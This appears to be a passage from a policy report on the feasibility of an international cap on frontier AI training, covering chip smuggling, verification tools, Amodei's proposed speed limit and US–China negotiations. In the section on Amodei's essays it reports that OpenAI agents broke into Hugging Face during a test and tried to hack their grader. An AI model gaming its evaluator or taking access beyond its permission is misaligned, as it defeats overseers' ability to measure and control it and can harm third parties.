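Even a perfect ban on new chip sales would leave countries outside the agreement with the chips they already had. In January 2026, Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* estimated that the five best-resourced developers together used less than half of the world's AI compute. Epoch AI could not trace 4.5 million frontier chips to a particular company. Koopmanschap and Barten say 1.12 million of these are probably in China, and they expect that investigators could trace many of the rest, leaving about a million unaccounted for.

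The stock is also growing quickly. The computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has risen about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. If that continues, governments that wait a year before controlling sales will have about 2.5 times as much existing compute to find.

Smuggling adds to these stocks. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. Epoch AI considers this gap consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggled chips, though the figure is far from certain because trade statistics can disagree for reasons other than smuggling. $3 billion would buy about 96,000 H100s at roughly $31,000 each, the price implied by Scher and colleagues' figures. A single developer with all of these chips could repeat the Grok 4 run in about five months.

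American prosecutors allege that at least $2.5 billion of AI technology reached China, according to The Standard's *Thailand's SiamAI denies exporting US AI servers to China*. They have charged Yih-Shyan Liaw, a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro, who has pleaded not guilty (The Straits Times' *Five ways the US and China clash over AI* (2026)). SiamAI, a Bangkok company accused of diverting Super Micro and Nvidia equipment, says it has never exported AI servers to China.

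Enforcement of US export controls has been uneven. On 23 November the Commerce Department blacklisted Megaspeed, a Singapore company under investigation for supplying American compute to Chinese customers, and six other firms in Southeast Asia. According to Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* (2026), the listing had reportedly stalled for months, although Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and others had pressed for it. A treaty that relied on one country's export officials would be vulnerable to the same delays.

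### Renting chips or moving the company

A developer that can't import chips may be able to rent them abroad. American rules from October 2023 barred the export of advanced chips to other countries if the chips were "for an entity" headquartered in China. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) explains that the rules did not clearly cover renting out time on the chips. Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand then became some of the largest importers. The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) now maintains that the 2023 rules already prohibited such rentals, which surprised many of the companies involved.

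Renting computing power is less dependable than owning it, because the host can cut the customer off. Treaty members could also require their data centres to check who their customers were and what they were training. That requirement would not cover existing large data centres in countries outside the treaty. Kyle Chan, a China specialist at the Brookings Institution, told Bloomberg that the United States would have to monitor data centres in several countries, and that any success would be a matter of degree.

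Companies can also move to another country. In May 2026 BIS confirmed that the licence requirement depends on where the parent company is headquartered, so a Chinese developer can't avoid it by buying through a subsidiary in another country (CM Trade Law's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026)). Quartz (2026) reports that it had been unclear how the requirement applied to Chinese companies with operations in places like Malaysia. If the parent company moved its real headquarters out of China, the developer would no longer meet that test.

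A frontier developer in a member state might also move to a country outside the treaty. Its staff could leave within weeks, and could take a copy of its model if nobody stopped them, but its data centres could not move that quickly. The new host would need tens of thousands of chips ready, so this route depends on the other routes already discussed. Members could forbid their companies to train above the cap anywhere in the world, much as India's chemical weapons law covers foreign branches, but it would be hard to stop researchers from resigning and emigrating.

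### China's own chips

China is the only likely outsider with a large AI chip industry of its own. Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, is the clearest evidence of what China can do. It runs on the company's own Ascend chips. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) puts its computing power at 81,000 H100-equivalents and expects 141,000 by early 2028. That is less than a tenth of the capacity of Colossus 2 in Memphis. Still, if all the chips could work efficiently on one run, Horinger could match the total computation used to train Grok 4 in about six months.

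Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* describes the software for Chinese chips as unstable, badly documented and full of bugs. It predicts that Chinese developers will keep preferring Western chips when they can get them, but says they can train on Chinese ones at a higher cost.

Huawei also can't make many chips, mainly because it lacks high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that sits beside an AI processor. Epoch AI expects Nvidia to have 11 times as much usable memory as Huawei in 2028 and to get nine times as much computing power from each gigabyte, so Nvidia would produce about 99 times as much computing power in total. If Huawei smuggled in ten times its domestic supply of memory, it would have as much memory as Nvidia but still produce only a ninth as much computing power.

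These comparisons matter most when both sides are racing. Under a treaty, it matters more whether China could exceed a fixed cap, and one per cent of Nvidia's output may be enough to do so. Horinger could pass the proposed ceiling of 10²⁴ FLOP in about nine hours. A chip embargo would therefore limit how far China could exceed the cap, and how many models it could train and run, but it could not keep China below a low cap.

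### Kimi K3 and the chips in Thailand

A dispute over Kimi K3 involved several of these routes. The Beijing company Moonshot AI released the model in July 2026 and promised to publish its 2.8 trillion parameters for anyone to download. The testing firm Artificial Analysis ranked the model behind only Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, according to Flanders-China's *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S*.

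On 22 July Michael Kratsios, the White House's top technology official, accused Moonshot of distilling its model from Fable's answers. *White House accuses China's Moonshot AI of stealing US technology* (Hamit, 2026) reports his claim that the company built a platform that kept changing how it gained access to avoid detection. Kratsios also said that Moonshot acquired servers with Nvidia's GB300 chips, which it could not lawfully buy, and used such chips in Thailand, "likely to train its AI models" (AsiaOne's *US accuses China's Moonshot of stealing from Anthropic's Fable*).

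The Chinese embassy in Washington called the accusations "entirely unfounded", and the foreign ministry in Beijing objected to the politicisation of technology. Huang Zhenxin, a Moonshot executive, had denied the distillation rumours a day earlier. He attributed Kimi K3's performance to the company's own inventions, including a training method said to halve the compute needed for a given performance (udn's *Kimi K3遭控蒸餾Claude 月之暗面：性能源自三大自研技術*). Moonshot had not answered the claims about chips by October, according to The Straits Times.

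Kratsios published no evidence, and *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) reports that researchers in several countries criticised him for this. The timing also counts against the claim about Fable. Dir.bg's *Разследване*, a Bulgarian summary of a TechCrunch article, quotes the researcher Braden Hancock as saying that Fable had been publicly available only since 1 July. That left two weeks, which was too short to generate the data, train a model on it and release it. Nathan Lambert of the Allen Institute for AI added that distillation alone no longer produces a model of this quality, because developers also need very large-scale reinforcement learning.

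However, Ryan Greenblatt published an analysis in which Kimi K3 identified itself as Claude in a significant share of its answers (The Insider's *Белый дом обвинил китайских создателей самой мощной открытой ИИ-модели Kimi K3*). Anthropic had also complained in February that Moonshot used fake accounts to hold 3.4 million exchanges with earlier Claude models. The simplest explanation for all the evidence is that Moonshot learned something from older versions of Claude and little or nothing from Fable. Even the learning from older versions is uncertain, because a model can also pick up Claude's name from text on the internet. Nobody has published enough to settle the question of the chips.

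Access to chips matters more for a treaty than distillation does. If the members' models stopped improving, distillation would help outsiders catch up, but they would need their own compute to pull far ahead. Distillation would also be very hard to prevent, because the outsider's model learns from the teacher model's answers, which are only text. Semafor's *US says China’s Moonshot stole from Anthropic* quotes its technology editor's view that governments can't stop software at the border and should strengthen their own defences.

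### What verification can detect

Treaty members would want to know if an outsider was preparing a large run. The table summarises the main tools for detecting this, using assessments from *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, from Koopmanschap and Barten, and from Scher and Thiergart's *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2024). The last column shows whether each tool would work on a country that had not agreed to it.

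| Tool | What it can show | Is it ready? | Does it work on a non-party? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supply-chain records | Where new chips go | Yes | Only for chips that members make |
| Satellites | Sites above about 10 megawatts | Yes | Yes |
| Electricity records | Large, steady use of power | Yes, roughly | Only if a power company cooperates |
| Physical inspections | How many chips a site has | Yes | No |
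| Software that recognises training | What known chips are doing | Only where operators cooperate | No |
| Devices on the chip | Operations performed, or location | No | Only on chips that members sell |

Supply-chain records are promising because so few companies make the essential parts. TSMC makes nearly all advanced chips, three firms make all the high-bandwidth memory, and ASML in the Netherlands is the only maker of the most advanced lithography machines, which print circuits onto chips. Scher and Thiergart would rather track chips from the factory than search for secret data centres. Some governments are starting to collect such records. In November Malaysia's trade minister said that data centres there would have to disclose their chip imports and power use, according to The Vanguard USA.

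Satellite images reveal large data centres mainly through their cooling equipment. In the test that Koopmanschap and Barten rely on, a program that classified satellite images found every site above 10 megawatts and missed all four below it, though that is a very small sample. The cooling equipment of a data centre with 1,000 H100-equivalents looks like that of a hospital or hotel. Power use also becomes less informative at smaller sizes, because between 335 and 1,325 data centres worldwide draw more than 10 megawatts, but between 10,000 and 30,000 draw more than 0.1 megawatts.

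Developers can also use distributed training, which spreads one run over several sites. Scher and Thiergart warn that groups of around 5,000 chips might together do a large run. Twenty such groups would have 100,000 chips in total, but each would be half the size that satellites can reliably detect. Scher and Thiergart expect anyone breaking an agreement to favour this method, although ordinary frontier developers still use a few large data centres. The slow network cables that Scher and colleagues suggest would make distributed training harder, but a country outside the agreement would not let inspectors in to fit them.

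Software can recognise training from patterns of power and network use with 95 per cent accuracy, but only in tests where nobody was trying to fool it. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* also notes that the software's accuracy falls when a training run is spread across several providers.

Devices on the chip are the least mature. H100s already contain counters that track their operations, but Nvidia designed them to find faults, and a determined owner could tamper with them. A secure version would take between 18 months and four years to develop, and about four more years to spread widely enough. Scher and Thiergart are more hopeful about one design, a protected processor that governments could add to existing chips after less than two years of work. On either estimate, a treaty signed in 2027 would have to start with inspectors, cameras and paper records.

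### The enforcement breaking point

Any of these tools may work well for large clusters but fail for small ones. Koopmanschap and Barten call the compute threshold at which a policy stops working its enforcement breaking point. They divide enforcement into three tasks: monitoring chips known to governments, tracking new ones, and finding hidden ones. The first two should still work at low thresholds but cost more. Finding hidden chips fails first, at roughly 10,000 H100-equivalents, and they can't rule out that a site of up to 100,000 would go undetected if a government were actively hiding it.

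Better methods push a treaty towards that point, because the compute needed for a dangerous model keeps falling. A rough estimate of the time left is:

years left = ln(compute needed today ÷ compute a hidden site can supply) ÷ ln(yearly improvement in methods)

Ten thousand H100s running for a year supply about 1.3 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Suppose the danger begins with models as capable as Grok 4, which took 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP to train. If training methods become three times as efficient each year, a hidden site of that size could train such a model about 15 months from now. If they become ten times as efficient each year, which is Epoch AI's best guess, it could do so about seven months from now. For a site of 1,000 chips, the figures are about 40 and 19 months. Even if satellites could find sites half as large, this would delay such a model by only about eight months at the slower rate.

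The calculation assumes that the hidden developer learns about every improvement, which is doubtful if leading companies keep their methods private. Koopmanschap and Barten suggest studying whether restrictions on research could slow the fall. They also admit that the 10,000-chip figure is based on a single analysis of public data, and that intelligence agencies may do better.

### How far behind are China and everyone else?

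On Epoch AI's capability scale, Chinese models have trailed the best American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, ranging from four to 14 months (Epoch AI). That estimate predates the Chinese model Kimi K3. After its release, Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, argued that China had caught up. But in *On Kimi K3*, the blogger thezvi notes that the model's preliminary score on the same scale fell exactly on the existing Chinese trend, and that it did better on benchmarks than in practical use. The best estimate of the gap still seems to be about half a year.

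The gap in compute is wider. Rhodium Group compares the AI compute installed in the United States with all the compute available to Chinese firms, including what they rent abroad. If Washington lets Chinese companies rent from American cloud providers, the American lead peaks at sevenfold in 2027 and falls to between three- and fivefold by 2030. With strict enforcement and no H200 sales, the American lead reaches twelvefold in 2027 and is between five- and seventeenfold in 2030, depending on how fast China's own chip production grows. A twelvefold lead equals about a year and a half of growth in the size of training runs at the present pace. Chinese developers have stayed closer to American developers than their hardware would suggest, and The Decoder's *Just like Deepseek, China's Kimi K3 is forcing Western AI labs* presents this as a challenge to the belief that compute determines capability.

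Countries outside an agreement can get fairly close to the frontier without training anything, because they can download an open model. In October, the best open models matched the hacking ability that the leading closed models had reached six to seven months earlier, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. This would stop working if China joined an agreement and its companies no longer published better models.

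Training a model from scratch is much harder for a third country. According to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs*, a developer with little compute can catch up by finding better methods, copying other people's, or training on the output of stronger models. A country with 10,000 H100s and access to the latest methods would be in the same position as the hidden site in the calculation above, so it might match Grok 4 in one to three years. With 50,000, it could match Grok 4 in under a year even without better methods. A country that had only a few hundred chips when an embargo began would probably need much longer.

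A chip embargo therefore gives governments very different choices. China could refuse to join a training limit and continue training with its own chips, at a higher cost and on a smaller scale. If Brazil or Thailand refused, they would have only the chips they already owned. So China could bargain over the terms, while most other countries would have to accept them or fall behind.

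## Would Washington, Beijing and the leading companies accept the same limit?

A limit on frontier training could not last long unless both the United States and China took part, and it would bind companies mainly through those countries' governments. In autumn 2026 the heads of several leading American companies said they wanted to slow down, but neither government had agreed to a slowdown by early December. The companies' best-known plan would also keep restricting China's access to chips, so it would not offer the two countries the same terms.

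### Dario Amodei's two essays

Amodei, who runs Anthropic, published the first essay in mid-September and gave two reasons for wanting a slower pace. One was that AI systems were increasingly helping to build their successors, a feedback loop called recursive self-improvement. The other was that OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a test that July, and had tried to hack the program that graded them. Amodei worries that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm of agents with similar faults could take over the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. He thinks an extra year or two of safety research would greatly reduce such risks.

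Amodei's plan has three steps, which need not happen strictly in order. First, every frontier company would give outside evaluators ongoing access like an employee's, so they could check how it trains its models and how the finished models behave. Anthropic promised to do this whatever its rivals did. Second, companies in democracies would agree on safety standards and limits to the rate of progress, with help from their governments. Third, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, above all China. NDTV Profit's *A 90-Day Wait Before AI Can Build Better AI?* reports that Amodei wants any such agreement to deal with the risk that parties secretly fail to comply.

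The second essay, dated 30 November, outlines an American law with five principles. The table follows the summary in *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*, from the Spanish-language technology newspaper Diario TI.

| Principle | What would happen |
|---|---|
| Risk assessment | A company assesses the dangers whenever it starts to train a new frontier model or use it internally, and reports serious incidents |
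| Testing and audits | Government agencies or licensed testers examine models, and regulators can block a release, a training run or internal use |
| Embedded evaluators | Every frontier company gives outsiders access like an employee's |
| Speed limit | A company waits 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to help build the next ones, except for safety work |
| Pacing | Regulators hold back models that pass set capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety |

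Amodei prefers these capability thresholds to compute caps, and he would leave a qualified agency to set the figures. Within one country, the thresholds have a clear advantage because a company could not get around them by finding more efficient training methods. Rival countries would find it much harder to check each other's compliance, because a satellite can reveal a large data centre but not how capable the models inside are.

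Throughout, the United States would keep its controls on chip sales to China and limit Chinese companies' use of data centres abroad. Amodei rejects a full pause partly because "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first". Anthropic had already argued, in a paper comparing two scenarios for 2028, that democracies must lead in AI and that export controls help defend their lead. American companies would therefore follow a common rule, while China would face an extra restriction whether or not it also slowed down.

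### Whom would the speed limit cover?

Amodei would apply the law to frontier companies and exempt smaller ones. In June, before he proposed the speed limit, Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* suggested a way to distinguish them. Its rules would cover models trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP if the developer earned over $500 million from AI or spent over $1 billion on AI research and development. The spending test would cover a well-funded start-up with few sales, which the revenue tests in California and New York miss.

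Anthropic has begun a much shorter version of the speed limit on its own. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model for research on making future models more capable. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reports that the wait could grow over time. The company has also delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Amodei describes these steps as experiments, not permanent commitments.

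If a company finished a new frontier model every six months, a 14-day wait would take up about 8 per cent of the time between models, and a wait of 60 to 90 days would take up a third to a half. The actual delay would be shorter, because the company's staff and its older models could keep working. Under the wording Anthropic has adopted, a follower whose new model only caught up with the leader would not have to wait. A law with the same wording would therefore hold back the leader first, much as a common ceiling on compute would.

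Chinese developers, who are roughly half a year behind, would not have to wait either. If every American model arrived 60 to 90 days late, the American lead would disappear after two or three generations, unless China slowed down as well. This is the worst case, but it explains why Amodei's plan depends so much on chip controls, which are meant to stop China from using the delay to catch up.

### Support from rivals and objections from critics

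Alberto writes in his newsletter article *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind expressed support soon after the first essay appeared. Altman also said that OpenAI would let in independent evaluators. But supporting a slower pace in general commits a company to much less than accepting a particular limit, and the three companies' interests differ. Alberto thinks the other American companies will struggle to catch up with Anthropic and OpenAI, so a rule that preserved the companies' current ranking would suit those two best.

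In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) questions whether the industry should be allowed to police itself. He agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous, but points out that Anthropic is winning the race it wants to slow and is preparing to sell shares to the public.

The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* argues that costly rules would stop new companies from growing into rivals. It also questions whether METR, the evaluator Amodei gives as an example, is independent enough, because a co-founder of one of its funders now works at Anthropic. Amodei's exemption for smaller companies only partly answers the cartel charge, because a growing company would face the full rules just as it began to threaten the leaders. The speed limit is harder to describe as favoring Anthropic, since Anthropic would often be the company that had to wait.

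Other critics think Amodei asks for far too little. The mathematician Olle Häggström compared the first essay to a driver slowing from 90 to 50 kilometres an hour in thick fog near the Grand Canyon, when he ought to stop. After the second essay, *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026) raised the driver's reduced speed from 50 to 85.

The blogger thezvi supports the five principles but doubts that the risk reports and audits would have much force, because a company could write its reports to satisfy only the letter of the law. He also thinks Amodei should say whether an indefinite pause would be desirable if every relevant country joined it. Amodei's fear of authoritarian states getting ahead would not apply in that case. If he would still refuse, he objects to stopping at all, and a guarantee of equal treatment would not change his mind.

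### Why can't the companies set an equal limit themselves?

Each company might prefer that they all slow down rather than all race. But a company that slowed down alone would risk losing customers, researchers and investors to the others. It also could not see whether a rival had kept its promise, since training and internal research happen in private. Embedded evaluators would help, and Amodei calls them the key step for making any pacing commitment verifiable.

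American antitrust law is another obstacle. The Sherman Act of 1890 forbids agreements among competitors that unreasonably restrain trade, and courts usually rule against an agreement to fix prices or limit output without considering whether it had benefits. A promise among rivals to train smaller models, or to release them less often, could look like an agreement to limit output.

An agreement between companies to slow down would not necessarily be legal just because its motive was good. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), the society had barred its members from competing on price, arguing that cheap engineering would endanger the public. The Supreme Court rejected this defence and said the society should take the argument to Congress. AI companies can still slow down separately, or campaign together for a law that binds them all. Judges are also more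 tolerant of shared safety standards than of limits on output, though the two would be hard to tell apart if a standard restricted when companies could train.

Amodei accepts that some coordination would be legally difficult, and NDTV Profit reports that he wants governments to grant limited antitrust exemptions for cooperation on safety. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the industry's request for an exemption a ruse and propose their own way to structure safety talks. An exemption carries a danger because companies that compare training schedules for safety reasons also learn when their rivals' next products are coming.

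Even a lawful agreement would bind only the companies that signed it, and the others could take business from them. Amodei says a single company that failed to comply could endanger the public, and he wants compulsory rules like those for aircraft and medicines. In his first essay, he calls regulating all American frontier companies the most effective method because it covers those unwilling to cooperate.

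### The White House accord

The closest the companies have come to a common promise is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence of 29 September. ("Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's official name for AI.) Six executives signed it with President Trump:

- Sundar Pichai of Google
- Dario Amodei of Anthropic
- Mark Zuckerberg of Meta
- Greg Brockman of OpenAI
- Elon Musk of xAI
- Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia, who has since resigned from the company

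Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* lists others who attended the meeting but did not sign, including Satya Nadella of Microsoft, Lisa Su of the chipmaker AMD, the Amazon founder Jeff Bezos, and Alex Karp and Shyam Sankar of the software company Palantir. Microsoft and Amazon both develop their own large models, so the promise did not cover even all the American companies at the meeting that might train one.

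The signatories promise four layers of control. A company monitors what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, an internal team checks that the monitoring works, an outside auditor or evaluator checks it again, and a committee of independent directors oversees the process. None of these controls limits the size or speed of training. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but nobody can enforce it in court.

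All six companies made the same written promise, but the checks may differ a good deal. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that there is no common government-appointed auditor and no single testing method. One company could choose a lenient evaluator and a rival a strict one, and both would have kept their word. The signatories did agree to meet regularly to develop standards, and the text allows for later laws based on the same steps. The accord leaves the work to companies for now because each is "responsible for developing its own technology safely", as quoted in IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign ‘super intelligence’ accord*.

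### Why Washington refuses to slow down

Trump rejected a slowdown after Amodei's first essay, according to Alberto. At the signing of the accord, Trump said that "whoever wins super intelligence wins" and that there would probably be no second place. On that view, any limit that let China catch up would mean giving up the win, and safety measures are acceptable only if the United States keeps its lead.

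Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who leads the AI talks with China, takes a similar position. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that he said in November that American companies had to stay ahead because their lead was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks. Administration officials disagree about how hard to press Beijing. Los Angeles Times' *A divided Trump team closes ranks ahead of AI talks with China* (2026) reports that Bessent pushed for months for tighter chip controls while other advisers resisted a commercial fight. They disagree about how to keep the American lead, but neither side proposes giving it up.

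David Sacks, the presidential adviser who objected to a threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP, also argues that nobody could verify whether China was complying with a slowdown. This objection is stronger against Amodei's speed limit than against a compute cap. Governments could probably detect a breach of a high compute cap, but they would have almost no way of telling from outside whether a Chinese company had waited 90 days before using a new model in its own research. Beijing could not check American laboratories either, which would be as much a reason for mutual inspections as for refusing a limit.

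### What Beijing objects to

*Global Times*, a tabloid owned by the Chinese Communist Party's main newspaper, attacked Amodei's proposal as an attempt to hold back China's AI and preserve "Washington's monopolistic hegemony in cutting-edge technology". It also said the plan would exclude China from global AI governance.

Amodei's own words give the first charge considerable support. He writes that pacing would give companies time for safety work without sacrificing "the United States' lead in AI", and he would keep the chip controls in place. An equal slowdown in both countries would therefore keep China behind. The charge of exclusion is weaker, because the plan's third step calls for coordination with China. But if the steps happened in order, China would join only after the democracies had settled their own standards, so it might have little say in writing them.

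An essay from the Toda Peace Institute, a conflict-resolution research body, makes a related criticism without defending China's interests. It argues that if the risks are as large as Amodei believes, a coalition of democracies is too narrow to govern them. It proposes a United Nations process on verification and would give a body with wider legitimacy the power to restrict dangerous systems. That would give countries a more equal say, but Washington and Beijing would each have to accept orders from an institution they did not control.

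The Chinese government's statements are milder than the newspaper's. In its Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023, it called for "equal rights, equal opportunities, and equal rules" for all countries, and opposed exclusive groups that obstruct other countries' development of AI. In July 2025 Premier Li Qiang proposed a world organisation for cooperation on AI. According to China's foreign ministry, as reported in Hindustan Times' *‘Respect, fairness, reciprocity’*, President Xi Jinping said at the White House in September that the two countries should draw on each other's strengths in AI rather than guard against each other, and should work together to prevent its misuse.

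These official statements and *Global Times* both oppose chip controls, but the official statements leave room for joint safety rules. They do not offer to limit Chinese training runs. An equal right to develop AI could even be an argument against a cap that took effect while American companies had the strongest models. Of the possible forms of cap, a common ceiling would fit the official Chinese position best, and a common growth rate or a fixed ratio would fit it worst.

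### What the two governments have agreed

Xi visited Washington from 23 to 25 September. The two governments set up a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with the next exchange due by November, and agreed to create a channel for communicating about AI incidents. The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) quotes these terms from the White House fact sheet, which also says relations should rest on "respect, fairness, and reciprocity". Amodei welcomed the channel. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that the summit produced no major breakthroughs, but analysts thought the new working groups could help keep disputes from escalating.

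The presidents met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said they had agreed that a human should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, and that no major operation should start without one. According to *Trump i Xi porozumieli się w sprawie AI*, by the Polish broadcaster TVN24, Trump said he and Xi had also agreed to create some joint safety mechanisms. Before the summit, Bessent had planned to discuss safety protocols and standards for testing advanced models with Vice-Premier He Lifeng. The Los Angeles Times noted then that their earlier talks had produced few tangible results.

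The military promise shows that both governments can accept an identical rule when neither would lose an advantage by it. Bessent said that it had nothing to do with competition. The promise also weakens the argument that Washington can't make any deal it is unable to verify, because an outsider could hardly check whether a human had approved a Chinese or American strike. But a limit on training would restrict the competition itself, so a government would gain much more by cheating.

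### Could a threat bring China to a deal?

In *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, Simon Goldstein and Peter Salib (2026) argue that the United States must be prepared to threaten to throttle trade to encourage a mutual deal, because they expect China to refuse permanent second place. The threat could work by changing what China expects to happen without a deal. A government that expects to catch up in an open race has no reason to freeze the present gap. If Washington could credibly threaten to slow China down without a deal, China might prefer an agreement that gave it some prospect of equality.

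For that to work, China must believe that the pressure would ease if it joined. This is in tension with Amodei's plan, which keeps the chip controls even if China cooperates. Under that plan, China would get a safer world by joining, but no better access to chips.

The United States has less left to threaten China with, because it already restricts chip sales and China, according to Bessent, has ordered few of the H200 chips it is still allowed to buy. But Chinese companies would not smuggle and rent so many American chips if they could easily do without them. GZERO Media's *The Trump-Xi summit can't escape the fallout of Nvidia's spygate* says the AI race would suddenly be much closer without the American advantage in computing power. Stricter enforcement could therefore still hurt China.

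China can restrict trade too. It refines most of the world's rare earths, metals used in magnets for cars, electronics and weapons. When Trump raised tariffs in 2025, China restricted exports of these metals, and GZERO Media says this retaliation made him back down. Evan Medeiros, a former White House adviser on China, says in Trivium China Podcast's *Nobody Knows Where the Line Is, and That's the Problem* that Beijing keeps targeting chokepoints tied to American national security rather than the wider economy.

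China still has this leverage. According to a White House fact sheet reprinted in Tulsa Today's *Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), the two countries were still working on American concerns about shortages of rare earths and other critical minerals. In November, after Washington tightened its rules on chips and rented computing power, China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* adds that China's suspension of its ban on exporting gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States was due to end later that month.

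A shortage of magnets can stop a factory within weeks, while a shortage of chips slows AI development over months or years. If each country cut off the other's supply, American voters and companies might suffer first. Washington therefore probably couldn't force China into a one-sided deal. A mutual deal is still possible, since each country could offer to stop doing something that hurts the other, and neither would have to accept a lower rank.

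Such an exchange would also require Trump to make promises that outlast his presidency. The Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November, and the economist Guo Shan, quoted in CNA's analysis of the Shenzhen summit, *Warm embrace, fragile truce*, says Trump now has less room to deliver what he promises. GZERO Media expects legislators to add more export controls to the annual defence bill. If Congress writes the controls into law, the president can no longer offer to lift them by himself, and Beijing would have less reason to slow its own training runs in return.

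The trade truce now lasts until 10 January 2027. Trump and Xi are due to meet in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami, with tariff cuts and the future of the truce already on the agenda.
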